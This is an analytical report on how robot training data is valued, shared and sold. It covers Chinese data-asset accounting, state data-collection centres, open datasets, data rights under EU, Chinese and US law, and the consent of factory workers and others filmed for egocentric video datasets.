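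Recording data on a balance sheet doesn't require a sale either. *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (2026), from the Chinese rating agency Dagong, describes Beijing's full chain of services, from registration and valuation through entry on the balance sheet to trading and financing. Under accounting rules in force since January 2024, Chinese companies can enter data at the cost of producing it. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data assets this way, the Commission reports, an average of about 28 million yuan each. Most classed the data as an intangible asset rather than stock for sale, which suggests they intended to use or license it.

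Cost is a particularly poor measure of robot data's value. Going by the earlier estimates for AgiBot's factory, a company with idle robots could value the same footage at more than three times what an efficient company would.

Some borrowers have gone further and raised money against data. Caixin's *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026) describes a local-government financing company in Zhejiang province that hoped to borrow against traffic and payment records from its car parks, but the attempt stalled over legal compliance. Caixin found that the market can't yet price most data, partly because there are so few comparable sales. A lawyer it interviewed said that companies keep their most valuable data to themselves, so the data that circulates tends to be worth less.

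Securities backed by data assets had nevertheless raised 20 billion yuan by May 2026, according to the Commission. Most relied on other income for repayment. In May, one issue of 532 million yuan relied on data alone, but a state-owned financial company guaranteed it, so investors were partly trusting the guarantor. Regulators halted approvals of new issues in June because they were concerned about weak underwriting and local governments using the securities to get around debt limits.

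These examples involve parking records and similar business data, not robot recordings. The risk extends to robot data because many training centres belong to or depend on the same local governments. If a centre could use its recordings as collateral, it would have a reason to produce more hours of them even if nobody wanted the data.

### Training centres as customers and suppliers

More than 50 state-backed training centres were operating or planned by the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo. The mid-2026 count given earlier was more than 70 in operation and 46 on the way, which suggests that the total more than doubled in six months, if both counts define a centre the same way. These centres buy robots, hire people to operate them and can use or sell the resulting recordings, so they are customers of robot makers and potentially also their suppliers.

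Tech Buzz China's *China's humanoid robots aren't ready* reports that the city government of Liuzhou, in southern China, both pays for a data-collection centre for UBTech, a maker of humanoid robots, and holds shares in the company through government-linked funds. UBTech also trains its robots on the floor of a local car factory under a collaboration agreement. The arrangement creates jobs, and the city gains if UBTech succeeds. But if a centre uses public money to buy robots from a company the city partly owns, the sale is weak evidence that anyone else would pay for the robots or the data.

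Each task at such a centre takes roughly 200 to 300 hours of demonstration, which would cost 100,000 to 300,000 yuan at the market price for teleoperation. That investment could lose value quickly, because a large stock of demonstrations for one robot is worth less each time a new general model needs fewer of them. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 needed only a few demonstrations of each new task, though work in a car factory may be much harder than NVIDIA's test tasks.

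Centres also have trouble matching the variety of real workplaces. Robot makers told Yicai that collection sites lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories. In a SiliconANGLE article (2026), Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, doubted that manual collection could be fast enough even with hundreds of people. Filming with head cameras in real workplaces partly addresses both complaints, but a centre that has already spent its budget on robots will be inclined to keep using them.

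### Why companies give data away

AgiBot uses recordings from its Shanghai factory in its own models and also sells them for up to several hundred yuan an hour, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hype or real cash flow*. But it released the 2,976 hours of AgiBot World for free. At November's prices for teleoperated data, those hours would have sold for about 1.5 to 3 million yuan if AgiBot could have found buyers for all of them. Five to ten humanoids would sell for the same amount at Leju's average 2025 price. A robot maker can treat an open dataset as inexpensive advertising, especially if researchers who train on it later buy the robot that recorded it.

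Xiong argues in *Data Hunger* that there is a larger strategic benefit, because a dataset's format and conventions spread when researchers around the world build software for it. Xiong points to NVIDIA, which used AgiBot World to train GR00T N1, the first model in its humanoid series. Leju is taking a similar approach with OpenLET, an open-data community whose datasets have been downloaded over a million times. Its 1,000 hours of recordings cover 117 skills. Gasgoo reports that China's industry ministry guides the community and that Unitree, another leading robot maker, is a partner. Rivals can benefit from such a project because a shared format saves each of them the work of converting everyone else's data.

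Public research bodies also release data. A state-backed humanoid-robot centre in Beijing and its academic partners released RoboMIND, which contains teleoperated recordings from four types of robot, all made using the same procedure.

Other releases help sell services. On 5 January 2026 a Chinese robotics company released the first part of 10Kh RealOmni, a collection made without robots that is planned to exceed 10,000 hours and a million clips. Developers can train on it directly from Baidu's AI computing platform, according to 智通財經 (2026). Baidu earns money when developers rent its processors, so it benefits from free data.

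Free data also reduces what sellers can charge. Each extra hour of data helps a developer less as its collection grows, so a newcomer that starts with 10,000 free hours should pay less for ordinary recordings. The effect may be small if the free recordings differ in kind from those on sale, but it gives sellers another reason to look for tasks and places that free datasets lack.

### Which data other developers can reuse

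The four channels leave buyers and later users in quite different positions.

| Channel | Who sets the specification | What a buyer can see before paying | Who else can use the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom contract | The buyer | Samples, or a small paid trial | Nobody, if the rights are exclusive |
| Exchange listing | The seller | A description and perhaps a rating or sample | Other buyers, if the seller permits it |
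| State training centre | The centre and its robot partner | Depends on the partnership | Often undecided until the centre sells or releases it |
| Open release | The company or institute releasing it | Everything | Anyone, within the licence |

Open releases are the most accessible, but their contents aren't useful to everyone. AgiBot World consists of recordings from AgiBot's own two-armed robots, so a developer with a different robot can download all of it but can't execute the movements. Custom egocentric video, such as footage of people sorting parcels, could help train many kinds of robot, but an exclusive contract often reserves it for one company. The most reusable data is therefore human video that a company releases openly or sells without exclusivity, followed by collections such as RoboMIND that cover several robots. Custom teleoperation is the best source of data fitted to one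 machine, and a buyer who needs only a few hours of it loses little if nobody else can use the recordings.

Technical formats limit reuse even where contracts allow it. Two datasets may measure a gripper's position from different points or record at different rates, or one may store the command and the other the resulting motion. Software can convert the units and layout, but it can't supply a touch signal or timestamp that nobody recorded. Zheng found that some data-service firms sell format conversion as a separate service, which suggests that buyers meet the problem regularly. According to the Commission, 24 Chinese exchanges agreed in May 2024 to align their naming conventions, transaction procedures and security measures. That should make datasets easier to find and buy, but robot developers would also need agreement on what each recorded number means.

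Requiring publication could do more to make publicly funded data reusable than setting up another exchange. A city that pays for a training centre could ask it to release a share of its recordings in a documented format, along with the robot's dimensions and the raw sensor readings. The robot partner would lose some of its advantage over competitors and might want a lower price for access or a delay before publication. But the recordings would still be useful if the partner failed or replaced the robot.

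## Who has the right to use and sell the data

A data company needs the right to license a recording, but in most countries that right isn't ownership. Unlike a kitchen table, a recording of a kitchen can be copied for a hundred developers to train on without anyone losing the original. Several parties also help make the recording. The household supplies the room and the dishes, the manufacturer designed the sensors, and an operator may have moved the robot's arms. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and home robots, cites this shared origin as a reason to regulate access and use instead of granting exclusive rights.

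Exclusive ownership of the data could also keep newcomers out of the market. If the first company to record people loading dishwashers owned the information about how they did it, a rival might need permission to record the same chore.

### What stands in for ownership

Contracts mostly determine who may use and sell the data. A data company's contract with a robot maker can limit how many models the robot maker trains on the data, whether it may pass the files on and when it must delete them. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a labour agency leaks footage to a stranger, the data company can sue the agency for breach of contract, but not the stranger, who never signed one.

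Copyright binds even people who have signed no contract, but it protects creative expression, not facts or effort. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in an ordinary telephone directory, despite the publisher's work in compiling them. A log of joint angles is much like those listings. Head-camera footage is harder to classify, because the wearer points the camera wherever the work is and makes few creative choices. A robot that films on its own has no human camera operator. EU law partly fills this gap by giving film producers a separate right in the first recording of moving images, even unoriginal ones. A European data company may therefore be able to stop people it has no contract with from copying its video, but not the hand positions in the same file.

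Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This suits recordings sold under confidentiality agreements. The law doesn't stop a competitor from filming similar kitchens, and it no longer protects data that a company has released openly.

None of these gives a household a copy of what its own robot recorded. For that, it needs a legal right of access.

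### A home robot under the EU Data Act

Under the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, a household that buys, rents or leases a robot is the "user". The "data holder" is whoever controls access to the data, usually the manufacturer. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), a robot may have no data holder if the recordings stay on the device and only the household can access them.

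To count as a user under the Data Act, a person needs a lasting right to the product itself. The European Commission gives the example of an airline passenger, who buys a service and so isn't a user of the plane. If 1X sold its NEO robot in Europe, both buyers and monthly subscribers would probably count as users. A household that hired robots for an hour's cleaning, as Tau's customers do in San Francisco, probably wouldn't. A company that builds its own robots and sells only cleaning visits could therefore record in European homes without giving the residents any rights under the Act. The same applies to recordings from a cleaner's head camera, because the camera belongs to the company or the cleaner.

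Article 3 requires manufacturers to design products so that users can get the data easily, securely and free of charge, in a machine-readable format. *Data Act and Physical AI*, a June 2026 guide by the international law firm CMS, explains that this design duty covers products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. According to the European Commission's guide, that date applies to each individual robot, not each model, so a manufacturer can't avoid the duty by continuing to sell an old design. The duty doesn't cover a robot that someone buys on a trip to the United States and brings home for personal use.

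Before the sale, the seller must also tell the household what kinds of data the robot can produce, roughly how much, and how to retrieve it. A company that provides a connected service, such as the robot's cloud software, must say whether it expects to use the data itself and for what purposes.

Article 4 entitles the household to a copy of "readily available" data, meaning data the holder can obtain without disproportionate effort. The copy must be as good as the holder's own and, where feasible, arrive in real time. This right also covers older robots, though the European Commission limits it to data generated since September 2025. Under Article 5, the household can also have the data sent to another organisation. The manufacturer may charge the recipient a reasonable fee, but it can't charge small or medium-sized businesses or non-profit research organisations more than the cost of providing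 the data.

Article 4(13), the provision that matters most for training, allows a data holder to use readily available non-personal data only under a contract with the user. CMS describes this as a reversal of the earlier default and concludes that a maker needs such a contract even to use the data for maintenance or to train a model shared by all its robots. For robots sold before the Act applied, the maker has to check its existing contracts or ask known users for a new contract. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still governs recordings of identifiable people.

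The contract may be one clause in the terms of sale. The maker has to state its purposes clearly and get the user's informed agreement to change them later. Consumer law also protects households from unfair terms. But Article 4(13) does not require a maker to pay for the data or to offer a discount to those who share it.

The Act's chapter on connected products doesn't apply to data from products made by small companies (fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets), unless they are tied to a larger company or work as subcontractors. Read literally, the exemption includes Article 4(13), which is in the same chapter, so a robot startup with 40 employees could train on non-personal data without the contract that a large rival needs. The Act also excludes prototypes, so a company testing unfinished robots in homes wouldn't have to give the residents a copy of the data.

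### What a household can do with its copy

Households may sell their non-personal data, and an intermediary can pool it. If 1,000 owners each shared an hour of robot recordings a day, they would produce 365,000 hours a year. Even if only a tenth of that were useful, those 36,500 hours would be more than the 23,500 hours of teleoperation that NVIDIA used to train GR00T 2.

The manufacturer has less freedom to sell. Article 4(14) bars it from passing non-personal product data to others except to fulfil its contract with the user. The manufacturer may sell combined or derived data if the contract allows this and buyers can't recover the individual recordings from it. For detailed non-personal recordings, the European Commission calls the user "the sole source of access". A developer that wants thousands of individual dishwasher recordings therefore needs the households' agreement, even if it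 negotiates with the manufacturer.

However, the natural buyers can't use this route, because neither the user nor a company that receives the data at the user's request may use it to develop a competing connected product. A rival humanoid maker can't ask NEO owners to request their recordings and then train its own robot on them. The ban protects the investment of the company that put the first robots into homes, but also its lead over rivals.

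The ban doesn't apply to competing services. A software company could use the recordings to teach the same robot new recipes, and a repair firm could use them to predict when a wrist joint will fail. Two products compete if they belong to the same market under competition law. A robot vacuum and a humanoid may not, so a humanoid developer could lawfully use vacuum recordings, though they would teach a humanoid little about using its hands.

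A company that develops a general model for many kinds of robot is a harder case. It doesn't make a connected product, so on one reading it may train on NEO recordings. But if it licenses the model to a rival humanoid maker, NEO's manufacturer can argue that the data helped to build a competing robot. Both arguments are possible because Article 6 forbids recipients to develop a competing "product", while the recital explaining the ban and the article on remedies refer to a competing "connected product".

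The EU also bars the large internet companies it has designated as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, from receiving data through Article 5 or paying users to hand over data those users obtained through Article 4. Gatekeepers can still make voluntary agreements with manufacturers. A holder has no duty to send data to a recipient outside the EU, so a Chinese or American developer would need a European presence.

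### Processed data and model weights

The right to a copy covers raw data and data that the holder has processed only enough to make it usable. For a home robot, this includes positions, speeds, forces and temperatures. Video is less clear because the Act excludes "content", such as films. The European Commission's guide distinguishes content made for people to watch from images that a machine uses as sensor readings, such as those from vehicle cameras. By that reasoning, the right should also cover a robot's camera images.

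The Act excludes information that a company derives through substantial further investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. CMS expects this exclusion to cover a fully processed 3D map of the home in most cases. Detailed labels and reconstructed hand positions may fall outside the Act for the same reason. Since processing can cost several times as much as recording, a household may receive only the cheaper part of a training dataset. A maker can't exclude raw data merely by encrypting or anonymising it, but it doesn't have to keep readings that the robot discards at once. This loophole is of little use to a company that wants to train on the readings, since training requires keeping them.

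It is also uncertain whether an operator's commands are product data. The manufacturer could argue that they record its employee's work, not the household's use of the robot. But the resulting motion is product data, and a developer can often train on the positions the arm reached instead of the commands.

Nobody has settled whether a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned, are "data" under the Act. CMS thinks this very unlikely, but the opposite view is arguable because the Act's definition covers any digital representation of "acts, facts or information". Even if weights count as data, a household would struggle to obtain them, because its right covers data generated by using the product, and weights come from training. The exclusion for derived data would probably apply as well.

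Misusing data could still affect a company's model weights. When a recipient uses data for an unauthorised purpose, such as building a competing robot, Article 11 allows the data holder to demand that the recipient delete the data and stop offering goods, "derivative data or services" based on it. The second demand applies where the misuse seriously threatens significant harm or where stopping the offering wouldn't be disproportionate. A court could plausibly order a company to withdraw a model on that basis without deciding whether the weights are data.

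Developers' rights in their weights are also uncertain. US copyright law requires a human author, but an algorithm sets the individual numbers. Companies that keep their weights private can rely on trade secret law, while those that publish them depend more on the licence, which may not bind someone who gets the file from another source.

### The amendments under negotiation

The Data Act may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. National governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council will then negotiate, so they will miss the end-of-2026 target that EU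 leaders set in March. The 2023 text applies until they agree, and every line of the new one can still change (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The proposal that matters most for robots concerns trade secrets. In exceptional circumstances, a data holder can already refuse a request if it shows that disclosing a trade secret is highly likely to cause serious economic damage. It must justify each refusal and notify a national authority. According to the Council of the EU's June note, *Guidance for further work* (2026), some governments want to allow more refusals and drop the automatic notice.

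According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission's proposal would also let a holder refuse to share data if it showed a high risk that entities from outside the EU, or European companies they control, would unlawfully obtain, use or disclose the data. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* specifies that the concern is countries with insufficient legal protection. A European repair company with a Chinese owner might then find it harder than an independent competitor to get recordings from a robot's manufacturer.

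### China's three rights and what a certificate proves

China's government divides rights in data instead of assigning them all to one owner. A 2022 policy document, the Data Twenty Measures, distinguishes the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to market data products made from it. Each right can belong to a different party. For example, a data company might hold the raw footage of a kitchen, a labelling firm might process it, and a third company might sell the finished dataset.

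Huang, Fan and Song, researchers at Zhejiang University, describe two systems for registering such rights. China's intellectual property office began regional pilots of "data intellectual property" in November 2022, and they now cover 17 provinces and municipalities. In April 2026, the National Data Administration published trial national guidelines for registering the three rights separately, so that companies could register once and use the result nationwide. By then the Hangzhou Data Exchange had issued more than 300 certificates under this second system, some of them in embodied AI. It is still unclear how the two systems relate.

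Data intellectual property covers processed datasets but not raw recordings. The province of Zhejiang requires a dataset to be lawfully collected, processed by algorithm, practically useful and the product of intellectual effort. Unedited kitchen videos would probably fail, but they might qualify once they were cleaned, masked to hide faces and sorted into labelled steps. The pilot regions had issued more than 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025. Zhejiang, which accounts for much of the activity, had issued more than 31,000 by April 2026.

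A certificate helps in court but doesn't make its holder the owner. Courts have treated it as prima facie evidence that a company obtained the data lawfully and controls it, which stands unless the other side disproves it. In one of the first appeals, DataTang sued a rival that had copied about 200 hours of its 1,505-hour collection of speech recordings. DataTang had released those hours under a licence that barred commercial use. The appeal court held that the recordings couldn't be a trade secret because they were public, but that breaking the licence and exploiting DataTang's work was unfair competition. It upheld damages of 100,000 yuan, or about 500 yuan per hour copied. At that rate, a company that copied robot data would pay no more than the usual market price for teleoperated data, and only if it was caught.

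Damages can be much higher. In a case over business data from Alibaba's Taobao, a Nanjing court found deliberate and serious misconduct and awarded the plaintiffs the full 30 million yuan they claimed, including punitive damages. The certificate again served as evidence, but the court based liability on trade secret and unfair competition law.

Registration also doesn't establish that the data is good or that nobody else has similar data. If a labour agency films the same chores for two clients, both datasets could meet Zhejiang's criteria, because each client obtained its own recordings lawfully. A buyer should still ask for the collectors' agreements and a random sample.

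Few holders sell their registered data. Huang and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, of whom 171 had commercialised their data. Most of the 171 used it in their own products, and only about 26, or 2.5 percent of the whole sample, had licensed it. More than half of registrants would have sold their registered data for less than 100,000 yuan, although products and services connected with it brought in an average of 4.54 million yuan in 2024. The researchers caution that technology, staff and customer relationships also contribute to those sales. They work at a centre that studies the system and helped run the survey, but these results don't make the system look good.

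Chinese regulators also restrict the use and transfer of data they class as "important" or "core", and the categories can change, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A certificate from Hangzhou therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can sell its recordings abroad.

### In the United States, contracts come first

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU Data Act, so the rights to use and sell a home robot's data depend first on the manufacturer's terms. 1X's promise not to sell owners' data, for example, is voluntary. Owners have no general federal right to obtain their robot's joint logs.

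Work contracts determine who owns any copyright in footage that collectors make. Under the US Copyright Act, an employer owns what employees create as part of their jobs, so a company like Encord would normally own the recordings its staff produce. An independent contractor usually keeps the copyright unless the contract transfers it in a signed document. Companies can easily get that signature online, because a federal appeals court held in 2013 that a person who clicked to accept a website's terms had signed for this purpose.

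The copyright transfer matters when a buyer demands exclusivity. A platform doesn't need a signed document to get ordinary permission to use a gig worker's video, but it does need one for an exclusive licence. Without one, a data company could still sell the video to many customers, but it couldn't validly promise one customer that nobody else would get it. This applies only if the footage is creative enough for copyright. Otherwise, the buyer depends on contracts and secrecy alone.

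State privacy laws limit what the contracts can do. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents get a copy of their personal information, ask for its deletion and opt out of its sale. It covers information that a company could reasonably link to a household, which may include a robot's logs. It applies to larger businesses and to those that get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, which could include a small data vendor. But opting out of a sale doesn't stop the manufacturer from training its own models, and the law exempts data that can no longer reasonably identify anyone.

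Illinois has a stricter rule for biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's hand or face geometry, and it forbids the company to sell or otherwise profit from the scan, even with permission. Software that reconstructs a worker's hands in detail might produce such a scan, though an ordinary video doesn't count as one. Some courts also require that the result can be used to identify the person. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a company with 10,000 collectors in Illinois could face claims of $10 million to $50 million. The law is a practical concern for HUMXN, whose home-services offer includes Chicago.

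The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act when a company deceives customers or treats them unfairly. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's maker of home cameras, of letting staff view customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully. A 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum also required the company to delete models it had built with users' photos. The FTC has warned companies against quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on data they collected under earlier promises. These cases give robot makers a reason to keep their promises, but they don't give households the right to have a model deleted themselves.

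### One kitchen recording in three legal systems

Suppose a large manufacturer sells a robot to a couple, and a remote operator steers it while it empties their dishwasher. The robot stores camera images and joint positions, which the manufacturer later labels and uses to train a model. The table gives the likely legal position in each of the three places. In all three, the manufacturer must also follow privacy law if people appear in the recording.

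| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train on it? | The manufacturer, under a contract with the couple | A company that collected the data lawfully or has the right to use it | The manufacturer, if its terms and state law allow it |
| Who may sell it? | The couple, or the manufacturer within its contract | A company with the right to market the data product | The manufacturer, unless its terms or state law prevent it |
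| Who can get a copy? | The couple and an EU company they choose | The couple, for their personal information | The couple in some states, for their personal information |
| Who can stop further use? | The couple, as far as the contract or the GDPR allows | The couple, for personal information; a company, against unfair copying | The couple in some states; the FTC, if the company broke the law |

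The rules on using data for training favour manufacturers that already have customers. In the EU, a company selling 10,000 robots can put the necessary clause into 10,000 sales contracts at little extra cost, while a developer without robots has to approach households one by one or go through an intermediary. American manufacturers have the same advantage and face fewer conditions. A developer without robots can start more easily in China, because the rights to hold and use data can belong to different companies and a registration certificate gives a data seller some evidence that the data was lawfully obtained. But registration doesn't oblige a manufacturer to sell its recordings.

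The differences in rules on sales affect data brokers most. An American broker may be able to buy the dishwasher recording from the manufacturer without speaking to the couple. In Europe, the broker would have to make sure that the couple's contract permits the sale, which raises the cost of small transactions but gives the buyer a clearer right to use the data. That could create a business for intermediaries that gather permission from thousands of households and share the proceeds. In China, the exchanges' legal reviews are more useful to a small seller than to a company like JD.com, which has its own legal staff and exchange.

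In Europe, the right to a copy most helps independent software and repair companies. A small firm could ask the couple for six months of wrist-motor readings and offer cheaper maintenance than the manufacturer, or use the dishwasher recordings to improve how the robot handles wine glasses. A company hoping to build a better humanoid gets no such help and would have to make its own kitchen recordings or buy data through an ordinary contract. In California, the couple could in principle give their copy to that company, because the state's privacy law does not ban building a competing product. But the copy might leave out much of the technical data, and few owners are likely to ask for one.

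Everywhere, use of the data is hardest to stop once training has finished. The Data Act gives the couple no right to have non-personal data erased, so joint positions that no longer relate to either of them may stay in the manufacturer's files unless the contract says otherwise. Even where they can have the video deleted, the model trained on it usually remains. A manufacturer that trained on data from early customers' kitchens can so keep much of the benefit after those customers withdraw, while a company that enters the market later still has to persuade households to share their data.

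## Consent from workers and from others on camera

A contract can give a company the right to sell a recording without showing that the people in it knew what they were agreeing to. For consent to count, people must know who will use the footage and for what, be able to refuse without losing anything they already had, and be able to change their minds later. Their consent covers only the purpose they were told about, so a company must ask again before using the footage for a new one. An employee whose manager hands out cameras is much less likely to have all these protections than someone who films their own chores, and a visitor who walks into the shot may have none of them.

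### Cameras on the factory floor

At the garment factory that 易 described in November 2026, managers handed out devices that looked like headlamps, and soon nearly everyone wore one for an extra 10 yuan an hour. Many workers didn't care where the videos went, but their indifference doesn't make the consent valid. A worker who doesn't care how the footage is used can still consent, but only after being told that it will train sewing robots, not just that there is a bonus.

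China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company that passes someone's personal information to another company to tell that person who will receive it and why, and to get their separate consent. Footage of hands may fall outside the law if nobody can link it to a person, but head cameras can also capture the faces of people at neighbouring machines. Managers may not know which company to name as the recipient when there are several contractors between the factory and the final buyer.

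A case from southern India looks worse. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, said she had been told three times to wear a GoPro, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). "Nobody told me anything about it," she said, after NPR's reporter explained that the footage would train robots. She earns $90 a month working six days a week, roughly nine hours a day, or about 38 cents an hour. The Chinese factory's bonus alone is almost four times that. She has worked there for ten years and says it is the only job she knows, so refusing would be a serious risk. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, calls the practice exploitation.

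A video of Indian textile workers in headsets had already caused a public outcry in April. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, a company in Karur that sells this kind of data, told NPR that robots would cost more than human workers in India, and Kapoor agrees. Shankar's Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees. That is some reassurance for workers in Karur, but Objectways also collects data for foreign clients, and a foreign brand could one day use robots elsewhere to pack its aprons.

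Indian law doesn't yet give these workers much protection. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires free, specific and informed consent for many uses of data, but under rules from November 2025, its main duties don't start until May 2027. The Act also lets employers use data without consent "for the purposes of employment", a phrase an employer might try to stretch to cover selling the footage.

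Labour agencies told 易 about an idea to put cameras on people working in certain "confidential institutions", which the article doesn't name. 易 couldn't verify this, and it may never have happened. If those people can't refuse the work, their consent wouldn't be valid even if they signed a form.

### Employee consent under the GDPR

A company needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to use footage of identifiable people. The realistic ones here are consent, a contract with the person, and the company's "legitimate interests".

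The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, thinks employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. Its 2020 guidelines accept employee consent only in exceptional cases. In one example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the staff who sit there for consent, and anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during the filming. A garment factory could similarly keep one sewing line free of cameras for workers who refuse. But if nearly everyone in the factory wears a camera, a worker who refuses still appears in other people's footage.

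The contract basis covers only what is necessary to perform the contract. It applies more clearly to a collector at a company like Encord, whose whole job is recording, than to a garment worker, because a factory can make shirts without filming anyone. The robot company that buys the footage has no contract with the worker.

To use legitimate interests as its legal basis, a company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh that interest against the effects on the people in the footage. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can sometimes use this basis. A developer could argue that blurred video of hands does workers little harm. A worker could reply that nobody who takes a sewing job expects to train a machine to do it, and the company must consider workers' reasonable expectations when it weighs the interests. The European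 Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make this basis easier for AI developers to use.

Workers can also negotiate as a group. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, which would include a camera that films a whole shift. An agreement with the council can't lower the GDPR's standard of protection, but it lets workers bargain over pay, breaks and resale of the footage without each confronting a manager.

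The GDPR also applies to some filming outside Europe, because it covers companies established in the EU wherever they process the data. MicroAGI, the German company behind Shift, therefore probably has to follow it when filming in New York apartments.

### Filming at home, with other people around

People who film their own chores usually know that they are training robots, and they can stop recording. But a platform that sells to many developers may not tell them who the buyers are or what the buyers' robots will do.

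The families of workers who record at home often haven't agreed to be filmed. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so an ordinary family video needs no legal basis. Filming for a company that sells the video is unlikely to qualify, even in the worker's own home. *Ego-OSCAR* (Palanisamy, Rathore et al., 2026) describes about 550 hours of video, mostly from Indian homes. The researchers required consent from the camera wearer and permission from the owner of the space, but they acknowledge that household members and visitors still appear. An owner who permits filming can't consent on behalf of other adults in the home.

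Customers are in a similar position. *HubEgo-100K* includes 415 hours of salon, barber and nail work. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, cuts out other people's faces, but much of this footage presumably focuses on a customer's hair or hands. A barber could at least ask each customer for consent and switch the camera off if they refuse. Asking everyone who passes a market stall isn't practical, so companies mostly rely on blurring or cutting instead.

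### What dataset papers report

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people working alongside a remotely controlled robot, has the most detailed consent statement. The roughly ten people on camera are full-time staff of the institution that made the dataset. They signed forms that described the five cameras and the risks, and explained that anyone could redistribute the video. They may refuse or withdraw without effect on their jobs, and they can take concerns to a reviewer outside their line of management. These measures address the main worry about employee consent, though the reviewer belongs to the institution's senior leadership and so isn't fully independent.

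For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) recorded employees of partner companies in 11 countries during their normal shifts. Every worker signed a consent form and received pay on top of wages, and the team promises never to use the footage to evaluate individual performance. Each employer also signed a data agreement, which gives it a reason to want its employees' signatures. The consent statement doesn't describe what the form told workers. It also makes the partner in each country responsible for following local labour and privacy law. That may not fully shift responsibility to the partner for the hours recorded in Spain, because when several companies jointly decide why and how to collect data, the GDPR lets people exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the companies' contracts say.

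Contributors to HubEgo-100K agreed that their recordings could be used to train and test AI and robotics systems, so they were at least told that robots are involved. In a datasheet based on a widely used list of questions, Hub Labs responds to the question about ethical review by saying that it collected the data as a company and not as an institutional study of human subjects. Hub Labs omits the list's question about whether people can revoke their consent, though it answers the questions immediately before and after it.

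*EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team sought no formal ethics approval for its 100 hours of tool-use video. Participants knew the purpose of the research and that the video might be made public, and they were not paid. Nearly all the contributors whose backgrounds the team documents are students. Students may find it as hard to refuse a professor as employees do to refuse a manager, and an ethics board would probably have asked about this.

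| Dataset | What contributors agreed to | Withdrawal | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HABIT | Filming and free redistribution | At any time, with limits after release | Internal, three reviewers |
| RoboCap-10k | A signed form, contents not described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| HubEgo-100K | Training and testing AI and robots | Not mentioned | No institutional review |
| EgoTools | Research use and possible public release | On request before release, less certain afterwards | None sought |
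| Ego-OSCAR | Recording, details not described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the five statements mentions resale for profit or the automation of a contributor's own trade. HABIT, RoboCap-10k and HubEgo-100K all use the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone sell copies, while EgoTools restricts its data to research. Automation matters most for RoboCap-10k and HubEgo-100K, because their contributors were mostly doing their own jobs. A mechanic might be willing to help a robot learn to hold a spanner but object to a robot doing a mechanic's job. Adding one sentence to the form would be enough to raise the issue.

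The CC BY 4.0 licence covers copyright and expressly excludes privacy rights, so it doesn't replace consent. A European developer that downloads identifiable footage still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

### Where a withdrawal request stops

Suppose a sewing worker has worn a camera for a month and asks the factory to remove her recordings. She can stop wearing the camera at once, though she loses the bonus. To remove the recordings, the factory has to work out which ones are hers. Hughes and colleagues describe camera caps that stay at the workplace, where staff rotate them and collect the recordings every one to three days. If nobody logged who wore which cap, the factory can't fulfil her request.

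If there is a log, the factory tells the contractor that arranged the filming, and the contractor tells the data company, which by then has cut the video into clips. At RoboCap-10k's average of 26 seconds per clip, an eight-hour shift could become about 1,100 clips, each with its own labels and hand positions. HubEgo-100K gives each contributor a permanent code, which would make that person's clips easy to find. RoboCap-10k's public files don't identify participants, so a worker would depend on the company's internal records to find her clips.

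A deletion request can get lost each time one company passes it to another. If four companies in a row each act on nine out of ten requests they receive, about a third of requests won't make it through all four. The GDPR requires a company that erases data to tell everyone who received the data from it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Elsewhere, a buyer may have to delete its copy only if the sales contract says so.

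Recordings in open datasets are even harder to withdraw. Song and colleagues promise to remove a person's recordings from the copies they control within 14 business days, but warn that they can't recall copies others have already downloaded. The Stack, a large open collection of computer code, has a better system, which requires users to switch to newer versions as programmers opt out. Hub Labs could try something similar, because everyone who downloads HubEgo-100K first gives a name and organisation. At present, though, users choose whether to receive updates.

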